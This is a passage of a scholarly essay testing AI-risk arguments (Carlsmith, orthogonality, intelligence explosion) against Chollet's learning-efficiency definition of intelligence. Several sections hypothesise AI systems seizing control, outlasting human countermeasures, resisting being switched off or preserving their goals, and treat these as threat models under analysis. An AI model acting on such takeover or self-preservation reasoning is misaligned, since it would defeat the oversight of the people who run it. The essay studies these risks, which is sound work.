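Premise 1 would still hold for any task where developers can make up for inefficient learning with more data. Software is a good candidate, because a computer can run a program and check the result millions of times. Military and political strategy are harder, because nobody can stage a million real elections, and a simulation only helps if it resembles the real situation. Inefficient learning also costs money, which matters because Premise 1 requires the systems to be "financially feasible" to build. But Carlsmith requires superhuman performance at only some of the tasks that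 confer power, so a developer doesn't have to solve the hardest cases.

Premise 2 would be largely unaffected. Customers pay for the work, and most don't care how many examples the system needed to learn it. Demand for the system would be weaker in jobs that change all the time, since each change would require more training.

Inefficient learning could strengthen or weaken premise 3. An inefficient learner may pick up a rule that matches its designers' wishes in training but not elsewhere, which would make it harder for them to guarantee good behaviour in every situation the system meets. But a system that copes badly with new situations may stop working in them rather than pursue power.

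Low efficiency would count most against premises 4 and 5. People who noticed an AI system taking control of something would fight back. They might change passwords, disconnect computers or feed the system false information, any of which would put it in a situation it hadn't trained for. A system that needed thousands of examples to adjust might lose. But a poor learner can still beat people who are trying to win, as OpenAI's Dota 2 system did against the public. Speed, numbers and preparation could also make up for poor adaptation, but finding out whether they would takes evidence about real systems, because a definition of intelligence can't settle it.

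Premise 6 is about the value of humanity's future, so the efficiency of AI systems has no bearing on it.

Suppose that low efficiency halved the probabilities of premises 1 and 5 and left the others unchanged. The overall estimate would fall from about 5% to about 1.3%. These reductions are invented, but they illustrate how a low score could make the conclusion considerably less likely. A low score could refute the conclusion only if some necessary skill could not be acquired inefficiently.

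The other substitution replaces advanced capability with superhuman learning efficiency. Premise 1 then becomes the claim that developers will be able to build systems that plan, understand power and learn more efficiently than the best humans. Premises 4 and 5 no longer follow from this as easily, because the systems may not yet be good at anything that confers power. The argument needs a new premise that they will become good at something that does. That premise brings back Carlsmith's advanced capability, so the new version is longer and still depends on all the original assumptions.

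### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Like Carlsmith, AI companies focus on specific capabilities rather than general intelligence. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds to decide which models need extra protection. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model crosses one of its thresholds if it could meaningfully help people with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat.

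Anthropic's 2025 policy includes a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework includes levels for instrumental reasoning, which concern whether a model could understand its situation well enough to get around human oversight. All three companies revise these documents often.

None of these thresholds depends on how much information the model needed to acquire the ability. One of OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement is based on speed, and is crossed when AI has produced a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. But this speed is measured in calendar time, so models that need a lot of information to learn could still cross the threshold by running on fast computers.

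This approach suits a company that has to decide whether it can safely release a particular model. But a test measures only the skills a model has when it is tested. A model that learns efficiently during use could later acquire a dangerous skill, including one that isn't on the list. For such models, a measure of learning efficiency would be a useful addition, even if it couldn't replace the thresholds.

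### Do risk arguments use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard case for AI risk depends on an ambiguity. They reconstruct the case from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only final goal. Together, the premises are supposed to show that superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

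Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, it must mean *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. In the orthogonality thesis, it must mean *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

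They then try using the same meaning of intelligence in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. People can think about their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons, so a mind that far surpasses people should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the premise about control looks doubtful. Programs already play Go at a superhuman level, and they pose no threat because they have no information about anything beyond the board.

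Advocates of the risk argument reply that a better Go program might start to consider the wider world. It might realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can realize these things could not also realize that some things matter more than winning.

Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent paperclip maker could consider a different goal, such as protecting ecosystems. But it would need some standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. In most situations, keeping its current goal will lead to more paperclips, so it will keep that goal.

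The paperclip maker might change its goal in unusual cases. Häggström imagines that it is captured by a stronger AI that cares about ecosystems. The stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return. The paperclip maker agrees because more paperclips will exist if it does.

Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider an idea from accepting it. A more intelligent system is less likely to believe that the Moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. Likewise, a Go program could consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility. But if "utility" means games won and the killing doesn't affect the number of wins, the claim is false, and an intelligent program would reject it.

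The reply answers the charge of ambiguity well. Considering more ways to reach a goal doesn't require giving up the goal, so there is a reason for the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary. The treatment of ethics is less convincing, because defining "utility" by the program's own goal assumes that there is no independent standard the program could discover. Häggström sees this problem and discusses moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants. He concedes that it leaves some issues unsettled.

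His argument also assumes that the system has one clear final goal. He doubts that people have one, and suggests that this is why we are so easily persuaded to try new goals. An AI system that learned from human writing might also lack a single clear goal, in which case reflection could change its goals after all.

Even then, Müller and Cannon would need the change in goals to make people safer. They mention in passing that there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligent being might come to accept them, though they don't advocate this view. A system that revises its goals could therefore become either safer or more dangerous. They also accept that purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

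### Skill and learning in the same argument

Chollet divides intelligence differently from Müller and Cannon. His formula takes each task's goal as given, so learning efficiency is a kind of instrumental intelligence and could serve any goal. If "superintelligent" meant "extremely efficient at learning", the orthogonality thesis would be easy to defend, and the dispute would be about whether people could control such a learner.

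The distinction between skill and intelligence helps with the question of how a Go program could ever think about anything other than Go. A trained Go program is a finished skill program, so getting better at Go would not enable it to rob a bank, which would take much broader generalization.

Chollet's distinction does expose another change of meaning. Someone might argue that AI systems surpass people at more and more tasks, so they are becoming more intelligent than us, and that something more intelligent than us could get around any obstacle we put in its way. This argument uses evidence of skill at known tasks to draw a conclusion about coping with new ones. The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that systems get better at learning as they gain more skills, or that they will have enough skills to cope without learning.

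It is a mistake to treat a system's run of high test scores as evidence that nobody could stop it. Carlsmith avoids this mistake because he refers to specific tasks throughout and treats the failure of human countermeasures as a separate premise. Bostrom's definition avoids it for full superintelligence. Chollet says that skill at a task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks, and a system that beat humans in virtually all domains of interest would have to beat them at that too. The mistake is easier to make about systems that are still far from that point.

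Inefficient learning doesn't prove that a model is safe. To refute Carlsmith's argument with a model's low efficiency score, a sceptic would have to identify a skill the argument depends on and show that no affordable amount of training could produce it.

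## Is there a limit to learning efficiency, and are humans near it?

If intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency, machines can become much more intelligent than people only if much more efficient learning is possible. In an online post in the spring of 2026, Chollet suggested that this efficiency has a limit, calling intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because further work on a ball makes little difference once it is nearly round.

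In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, the blogger Alex Towell quotes the post and takes Chollet to mean that human intelligence is already close to the bound. Chollet doesn't quite say that in the quoted passage, where he writes only that the ball is nearly spherical "at some point". But he was mocking the idea of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000, and his reply would be weak if the bound were far above human intelligence.

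A guessing game shows why learning efficiency could have a limit. Someone draws one of 1,024 cards, and a player has to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Each answer can at best halve the number of remaining cards, so no player can reliably identify the card in fewer than ten questions. A player who usually needs eleven is close to perfect. If learning in general has a similar limit, and people are as close to it as that player, no machine will ever be a hundred times better at learning than people are.

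Chollet is also right that an IQ of 10,000 means nothing. IQ ranks people against one another, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so roughly one person in 8 billion would score above 195 and there is nobody left to rank beyond that. But warnings about AI don't need such a scale. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that intelligence is not a simple scalar but that there are still levels AI has not reached. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also rejects a single scale of intelligence, because an AI system can be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others.

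### Did Chollet change his mind?

The idea of a conversion ratio predates 2026. *On "On the Measure of Intelligence" by F. Chollet (2019)* (2020), a summary of Chollet's paper, describes the formula as a conversion rate between what a system knows now and how well it can perform in an uncertain future.

In the paper, though, Chollet saw "no *a priori* reason to assume human cognitive efficiency is an upper bound". He thought researchers might build systems that generalize better than people, or over a wider range of tasks, and he would call their intelligence "beyond that of humans".

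The two statements are compatible, because people can be near a bound without being at it, and the lack of an *a priori* reason doesn't rule out an empirical one. But the emphasis has changed a lot. In 2019 superhuman efficiency was an open possibility of unknown size, while on Towell's reading of the 2026 post it would be a small improvement. Showing that the improvement would be small requires evidence about how efficiently people learn compared with the best possible learner, which Chollet's formula can't provide.

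### The formula has no maximum of its own

The formula scores a system on each task by GD / (P + E), generalization difficulty divided by priors plus experience. GD can't exceed 1, but nothing in the formula stops P + E from shrinking towards zero. If GD is 0.5, a system scores 1 when P + E is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.05, and 100 when it is 0.005.

A ceiling appears only with a further premise about the least information a task requires. Suppose that just one program can do the task, so the learner must end up with all of the shortest solution. Leaving luck aside, whatever it knows about that solution at the end, it either had at the start or received in training. P + E is therefore at least 1. Since GD is at most 1 − P, as shown earlier, the ratio has a limit:

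$$\frac{GD}{P + E} \leq 1 - P \leq 1 \quad \text{(up to small constants)}$$

Usually many programs would work, and a learner can succeed with only part of the information in the shortest one. If it needs at least a fraction m of that information, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 1/m, which is 2 when m is a half and 100 when m is a hundredth.

So the formula is compatible with Chollet's bound but doesn't imply it, and the height of the bound depends on the task. Nobody knows the value of m for learning to drive or to negotiate, and no general method could work it out, because m is a fraction of an uncomputable length.

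### Solomonoff induction, the ideal learner

Towell takes the optimum to be Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in the 1960s. In this method, a learner sees a string of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time, and tries to predict the next.

The learner starts with every program that could print such a string and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program gets half that. Whenever a new symbol arrives, the learner discards the programs that would have printed something else. It then predicts the next symbol by adding up the weights of the remaining programs that would print each possibility. After 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, countless programs still fit, but "repeat 01" is so short that it has far more weight than a long program that prints the same six symbols and then something different.

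In symbols, the total weight behind a string x is:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,\to\, x} 2^{-|p|}$$

The sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the program's length in bits. The probability that the next symbol is 1 equals the weight of x followed by 1, divided by the combined weights of x followed by 0 and x followed by 1.

If a 100-bit program produces the string, this learner makes at most 100 mistakes, even if the string never ends. The weights of all programs add up to no more than 1, provided that no program is the beginning of another. Each time the vote goes wrong, the learner discards the programs that voted for the wrong symbol, which held at least half of the remaining weight. After n mistakes, the weight left is therefore at most 2⁻ⁿ. The program that produces the string is never wrong, so it keeps its weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and n can't be more than 100.

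A similar bound holds if the string is partly random, like the tosses of a biased coin:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(M_t - \mu_t)^2\right] \leq \frac{\ln 2}{2}\, K(\mu)$$

Here μₜ is the true probability that the next symbol is 1, Mₜ is the learner's estimate, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the random process. If that length is 100 bits, the squared errors add up to less than 35 on average. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the learner can expect to be off by at least 0.1 in fewer than 3,500 predictions, even if it makes infinitely many.

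A specialist can still do better on its own subject. If its designers built in the 100-bit program, it makes no mistakes. But its advantage can't be much larger than the amount of information they built in, and Chollet counts priors to correct for that information. Solomonoff's method is therefore a reasonable candidate for the top of his scale.

No computer can run this learner. If one could, a slightly longer program could check each of the learner's predictions and print the opposite symbol. The learner would then be wrong about every symbol in a string that a fairly short program prints, which contradicts the limit on its mistakes. The same method works against any predictor that does run on a computer, so each of them gets every symbol wrong on some orderly string. A programmer could always improve a predictor by adding the string it fails on. Over all possible tasks, then, there is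 always room for improvement, though most of these improvements would be useless in practice.

Like Chollet's formula, the ideal depends on the choice of programming language. Changing the language can add only a limited number of mistakes, which hardly matters over an endless string. But people often learn a rule from three examples, and a difference of a few hundred bits in program length could exceed all the information in the examples. People might look nearly ideal if the language has short words for objects, agents and small numbers, and very inefficient if it doesn't. Anyone who says that humans are near the optimum has to specify the language and defend the choice.

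Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice of language matters even more for a learner that has to act. They studied AIXI, an ideal agent that combines Solomonoff's method with planning. With a badly chosen language, AIXI can start out almost certain that it will get no further reward if it departs from one particular course of action. It therefore never does, and never finds out that it was wrong. Leike and Hutter conclude that the universal intelligence score, which Hutter had helped to devise, is entirely subjective. The ARC-AGI-3 games also require a player to act in order to learn, so the limit on Solomonoff's mistakes doesn't automatically apply to them.

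### No Free Lunch

Towell's main objection to the round ball analogy is the No Free Lunch theorem, under which any two problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

For example, suppose a forager finds four mushrooms, learns whether each of the first three is edible, and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible combinations of edible and poisonous mushrooms. Whatever the forager learns about the first three, exactly two combinations still fit, one with an edible fourth mushroom and one with a poisonous one. Averaged over all 16, every method of prediction is right half the time, including guessing the opposite of whatever the evidence suggests.

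Towell writes that the theorem guarantees that Chollet's ball is flat wherever evolution did not test it. This is too strong, because the theorem treats all problems as equally likely. Chollet had pointed out in 2019 that the problems of our universe, with its particular laws of physics, are not equally likely. In a real wood, for example, similar mushrooms tend to be equally safe. Most of the problems the theorem covers have no pattern, so no learner could learn them. The theorem proves that some learner beats people at some conceivable problem, but not that anyone will ever face that problem.

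Well-known AI researchers have had the same dispute. In a 2026 paper described in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, Goldfeder, LeCun and others argue that people cover only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems and feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already said that people who make similar arguments confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis has the stronger argument, because most possible problems are noise. The paper's example of Magnus Carlsen, who is good at chess only by human standards, is stronger evidence for its view. But it concerns skill rather than learning efficiency, and the computers that outplay him may have needed far more practice than he did.

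### What people find hard

Chollet's own 2019 paper contains better evidence that humans are not near-optimal. People are good at finding short routes between points, but they often do no better than random search when there are very many points or when the distances don't behave like distances on a map. They are very good at fitting flat shapes together, much worse with solid ones, and almost unable to do it in four dimensions, perhaps because the brain's navigation system evolved for moving around on the ground. They also struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers or to plan more than a few years ahead.

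These are limits on what people can do, not on how efficiently they learn, but they still affect the score. When the formula requires a fixed level of skill, a task adds nothing to the score of a system that never reaches that level. Suppose people achieve 90% of the maximum score on familiar tasks and can't do unfamiliar ones at all. They get 81% of the maximum overall if nine out of ten tasks are familiar, but only 45% if five are.

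Chollet could restrict the claim to tasks that matter to humans, the scope he recommends for AI. The claim would then be that people are near-optimal at learning the kinds of things people learn. That is more believable, but partly circular, because the scope leaves out many of the tasks at which people are worst. He noticed the same problem with intelligence tests, which contain only tasks that humans can perform.

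Even within that scope, people differ. In one public ARC-AGI-3 game, only 2 of 14 players finished, although all 14 could have tried the same moves. Unless the two who finished had more relevant experience or better luck, the other 12 were well short of the best possible. GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many moves per level as the human standard, so the typical successful player was not within a few percent of the fewest moves possible. Astra may have had more relevant practice before the test, which would reduce its score under Chollet's formula, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the claim that people are already near the limit of learning efficiency.

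The evidence that humans are near the limit is mostly a comparison with AI models. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, emphasizes that these models train on far more text than a person ever sees. Towell cites human scores of about 85% on the ARC puzzles, with AI well behind, but AI systems have since scored higher than that on the first two versions. Even if humans learn more efficiently than AI models, that doesn't show they are near the limit.

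Hector Zenil of King's College London uses the ideal learner as the standard. In an interview in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he defines superintelligence as abstracting flawlessly and predicting everything that isn't random, and says that humans fall short. But this is true by definition, because he requires a superintelligence to be superhuman. His answer doesn't show how far short humans fall.

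### Can a notebook make up the difference?

Chollet accepts that machines will have other advantages, such as speed, a larger working memory and perfect recall. Towell quotes him as saying that these are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". In his 2019 paper, Chollet made the related point that people can solve more kinds of problems when they pool their efforts or use outside resources, though he called this gain incremental.

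Towell replies that a notebook stores information but doesn't let anyone think about all of it at once. On his account, people can hold about seven items in mind, a limit that suited the problems our ancestors faced. He says this limit forces us to compress what we see into simple ideas, which is why we generalize so well, but also keeps us from seeing any pattern that exists only among hundreds of variables together. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which succeeded where decades of human effort with supercomputers had not.

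AlphaFold is a poor example for a dispute about learning efficiency. It trained on the structures of more than 100,000 proteins that laboratories had worked out, so in Chollet's terms much of its skill came from extensive experience rather than efficient learning. Because people built it, Chollet could also count it as one more external tool.

A pattern among hundreds of variables can also be within human reach. For example, a lamp might be on when an odd number of 500 switches are up and off otherwise. Someone who sees only 499 of the switches can't predict the lamp better than chance, so the pattern depends on all 500. Yet anyone can work out the answer by going along the row and keeping track of whether the count so far is odd or even. With enough paper, a person could in principle carry out any calculation that a computer can, including AlphaFold's.

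But it would take far longer than a lifetime, so Towell is right that a notebook doesn't make people equal to machines. The remaining gap is mainly in speed, though, which Chollet's formula leaves out.

Towell also suggests that hunches are a sign of wasted information. A mechanic who senses that an engine is about to fail has noticed a pattern she can't put into words. If she acts on the hunch, it doesn't show inefficiency in Chollet's sense, because his formula measures what a learner can do, not whether she can explain it. The information is wasted when she can't teach the pattern to anyone else.

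### What a ceiling would limit

A real ceiling would limit how much any mind could conclude from a given set of observations. No AI system could reliably name the card after nine questions or predict a fair coin. To choose between two theories that fit all the data equally well, it would have to prefer one in advance or run an experiment that distinguishes them. This counts against the idea that a superintelligence could work out everything about the world from very little evidence.

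The amount a system knows has no such limit. If a machine has learned that a certain player always draws one of 16 favourite cards, it needs only four questions to identify the card. Chollet's formula counts that knowledge as a prior and lowers the machine's score, even though the machine has become harder to beat. A system that learned exactly as efficiently as humans could keep gaining skill as long as it received new information, and it could do so faster than people or in many copies at once.

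Small advantages in efficiency can matter too. If a machine has a 55% chance of winning each round against a person, and the rounds are independent, it will win a 1,001-round match more than 99.9% of the time. A "marginal" improvement in learning about an opponent could decide a long conflict, though it would matter little in a short one.

Towell's deepest worry is that people could build systems whose reasoning is too long or complex for them to follow, and then have no way of steering them. This could happen even if humans already learn as efficiently as possible. Tools for checking those systems might be just as hard to understand. He overstates the problem, because people can often check an answer without following how a machine reached it. As he acknowledges, a laboratory can crystallize a protein and see whether the predicted shape is right, though nobody could test a ten-year plan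 for an economy that way before acting on it.

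## Does the definition make runaway self-improvement less likely?

The definition makes runaway self-improvement only slightly less likely. A ceiling on learning efficiency would stop AI systems from becoming ever better learners, but AI progress could still run away. Systems would only have to become useful enough in AI research that each improvement brought the next one sooner, and they could get there through practice, speed or large numbers.

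### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War, made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes only a few lines and has these steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person.
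2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the improvements would keep coming fast enough.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good never states step 4. He goes straight from machines that design better machines to an explosion that "unquestionably" follows, and most of the later dispute is about whether the explosion would follow. He called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought someone would probably build one in the twentieth century.

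Good's earlier sketch (1962) is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence. Engineers build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then a baby, then a baby Newton. They educate the last one, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. In this sketch, the explosion depends on what the machine has learned as well as on how well it can learn.

### Chollet's 2017 essay

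Chollet published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017, two years before his definition. He argues that a mind's surroundings limit it more than its brain does, so improving the brain alone won't cause an intelligence explosion.

François Chollet argues that all intelligence is specialized for a situation. Human brains come with expectations about hands, a mouth and moving eyes, and he doubts that a newborn's brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. Children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, don't develop human intelligence. He compares improving a brain by itself to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which does nothing for the rest of the factory.

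If brains were the bottleneck, he continues, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power and would solve problems that defeat everyone else, but most of them don't. In *François Chollet*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that Einstein achieved what he did because he was a genius who met a big problem at the right time, and that many other geniuses probably never meet such a problem.

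Chollet also places much of human intelligence outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a passage that likens one scientist's thinking to a single transistor on a chip. No human brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself, and Chollet expects no single AI system to do so either. Civilization as a whole might, over a long time.

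Finally, Chollet argues that self-improving systems already exist and haven't exploded. Science, for example, produces better computers and instruments, which help scientists make further discoveries. Yet he says physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. On the podcast, he cites work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the importance of past discoveries. If science were exploding, the total importance of discoveries would rise sharply from one decade to the next. According to him, it has stayed flat even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. He attributes this to later discoveries needing more training, more coordination and more expensive equipment.

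### Which of these arguments does the definition support?

The definition best supports the argument that the environment limits self-improvement. Skill comes from priors and experience, so even an ideal learner has to wait for information it doesn't already have. That is a serious limit in medicine, where a trial can take years, but a much weaker one in programming, where a computer can test code in seconds.

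The definition only partly supports the claim that intelligence is tied to a situation, because the range of tasks in its formula can be very broad.

The argument about civilization fits the definition poorly, because the definition counts the knowledge in books and computers as prior knowledge or accumulated skill, not intelligence. A civilization that adds to this knowledge becomes more capable, but not necessarily more intelligent. The definition also has no bearing on whether progress is linear or explosive, because that is a question about speed and the formula doesn't include time.

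### Replies to the essay

Yudkowsky's reply, published by MIRI, answers the essay almost line by line. He agrees that any learner needs some experience, but argues that Chollet's conclusion holds only if it needs a lot. He thinks it would matter little if an AI system took three days to learn to control an octopus's body. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that started with only the rules of Go and surpassed the best human play after three days of practice against itself.

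AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games in three days of training, which makes it a poor learner by Chollet's later definition. But this inefficient learning took little time, because a computer could supply the experience.

Yudkowsky also rejects the argument from people with high IQs. He argues that human brains are so alike that the differences between them reveal little about what a very different mind could do, just as the inability of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets doesn't show that humans can't. He then imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with access to computers but not to new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI progress would be about 50 times faster.

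That guess assumes few bottlenecks. If the researchers did the same mix of work as before, thinking a thousand times faster would make progress 50 times faster only if thinking had taken up about 98% of their time. If it had taken up 90%, progress could be at most 10 times faster. Chollet is right that something else eventually becomes the bottleneck, but research could speed up enormously before that happens.

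Yudkowsky points out that the many brains in a civilization don't add up to one much better brain, because people share ideas slowly. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. Crivello, who says that AI is outside his competence, adds that a company with one AI system good enough for research could run a million copies of it, which nobody can do with a brilliant scientist.

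The critics disagree about whether scientific progress is linear. Yudkowsky notes that the world economy has grown exponentially, but he broadly agrees that science has not sped up in recent decades, which he blames on human bureaucracy. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who accepts parts of the essay, says that science has been accelerating, since computer simulations help physicists and quantum physics helped engineers build better computers. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone has rarely made individuals influential. But he thinks a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. The simulated people would not need to learn more efficiently than people do now.

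Economic output and expert ratings measure different things, so neither settles the matter. Science is also an imperfect model for AI research. Scientific discoveries give scientists better tools but don't produce more scientists, whereas AI research can produce systems that do research themselves. Chollet also suggests on the podcast that spending on science adjusts to keep progress linear, because that is what scientists expect. If so, the steady pace partly reflects how much people choose to invest, and it wouldn't constrain a company determined to go faster.

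On the same podcast, Chollet concedes that ability at one specific kind of task could probably explode "to some extent". AI research might be such a task.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad makes a separate case that doesn't depend on any definition of intelligence. He suggests Chollet's definition as one possible measure but invites readers to use another if they prefer. He is willing to assume that AI could come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by orders of magnitude.

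Exponential growth may not be fast enough for runaway self-improvement. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, points out on its blog that a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially but won't suddenly make anyone rich. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. Many advocates of the runaway scenario therefore assume growth that is faster than exponential. In one model from Bostrom's book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level after 17.9 months and would be infinite after 18.

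Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs very strong evidence, because fast growth often ends. A well-known model from 1960 had the world's population reaching infinity in 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the projection he cites levels off at about 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars spent on research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but the same amount of research achieved only an eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971. He thinks AI researchers would face the same problem, because it comes from the subject and not from the people studying it.

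Bottlenecks and physical limits could slow self-improvement further. If programmers can shorten nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time but not the rest, it can never run more than ten times as fast. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

His argument from performance is weaker because it depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess and Go, exponentially more computing power has produced only linear gains in Elo, which rates players by their results. But Elo is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means about 100 to 1, so steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in the odds of beating a given opponent. Any claim about how fast intelligence grows depends on the choice of scale in the same way.

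Thorstad's reply to the philosopher David Chalmers comes closest to Chollet's definition. Chalmers argues that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person, designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing much. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed what he did.

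Chollet's definition explains why an intelligent machine could be bad at designing AI systems. Designing them is a skill, so even a superb learner could be bad at it until it had enough relevant experience.

### When does feedback run away?

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let L be the level of whatever AI systems are improving, and let its rate of improvement depend on L itself:

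$$\frac{dL}{dt} = c\,L^{k}$$

The constant c sets the initial speed, and k determines how strongly each improvement helps with the next. Suppose L starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year. The table shows how long each doubling takes.

| k | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
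| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

When k is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so growth is slower than exponential but never stops. When k is 1, growth is exponential. When k is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If k is 2, the doublings shorten so fast that L would reach infinity after ten years. That is impossible, so k would have to fall at some point, but L might be very high by then.

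For example, suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI system that does AI research. The copies find a way to halve the computing power each one needs, so the company can run 2,000 copies on the same chips. If halving it again takes four times as much work, the 2,000 copies will need twice as long as the first 1,000 did, and k is 0. If it takes twice as much work, they will need the same amount of time, and k is 1. If it takes the same amount of work, they will need half the time, and k is 2.

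An intelligence explosion can still happen if good ideas become harder to find, as long as the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Those researchers can be copies of one AI system, and no copy is more intelligent than the original in Chollet's sense.

### Efficiency, research skill or capability?

The answer depends on what L stands for. If it is skill-acquisition efficiency and Chollet is right about an optimality bound, L must eventually stop growing, whatever k is today. If the bound is twice the current level and k is 2, AI systems would reach it after five years and then stop improving. That would rule out an endless intelligence explosion, but not a fast rise to the bound.

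If L is skill at AI research, the bound on efficiency doesn't apply, because a system can also gain skill through more practice. Inefficient learning could still keep k low where practice is slow or expensive. A system learning to write faster code can try thousands of versions a day. One learning which research directions will succeed may wait weeks for each large training run to finish, and if it needs thousands of these results, the loop will be slow. Chollet's idea of efficiency is most useful to the sceptic where practice is slow or expensive.

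If L is total capability, it also includes the number of copies, their speed, their tools and the money to buy more chips, so it could run away while learning efficiency stayed the same. Human history provides a partial precedent. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a wider ability to solve problems that includes the use of tools. What people can do with their tools has obviously changed, even though human intelligence, they say, has not changed much.

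### Is the loop strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt so far to put numbers into this kind of model. In the paper, L is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given level falls. Chollet's efficiency is about information instead, although a method that needs fewer examples will often need less computing power too.

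Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a self-sustaining acceleration if progress would keep speeding up even with no additional people or chips. In traditional industries, k is well below 1, which supports Chollet and Thorstad. The loop through AI capabilities is an addition that those industries never had. With it, k exceeds 1 if:

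$$R \times B \times S > 1$$

R is the return to research, S is how much better algorithms raise capability, and B is how much higher capability boosts research.

They estimate that algorithms and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, which makes R equal to 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A model gains about 6.5 points on the index each time its effective computing power is multiplied by 2.7, so S is 6.5. B therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive.

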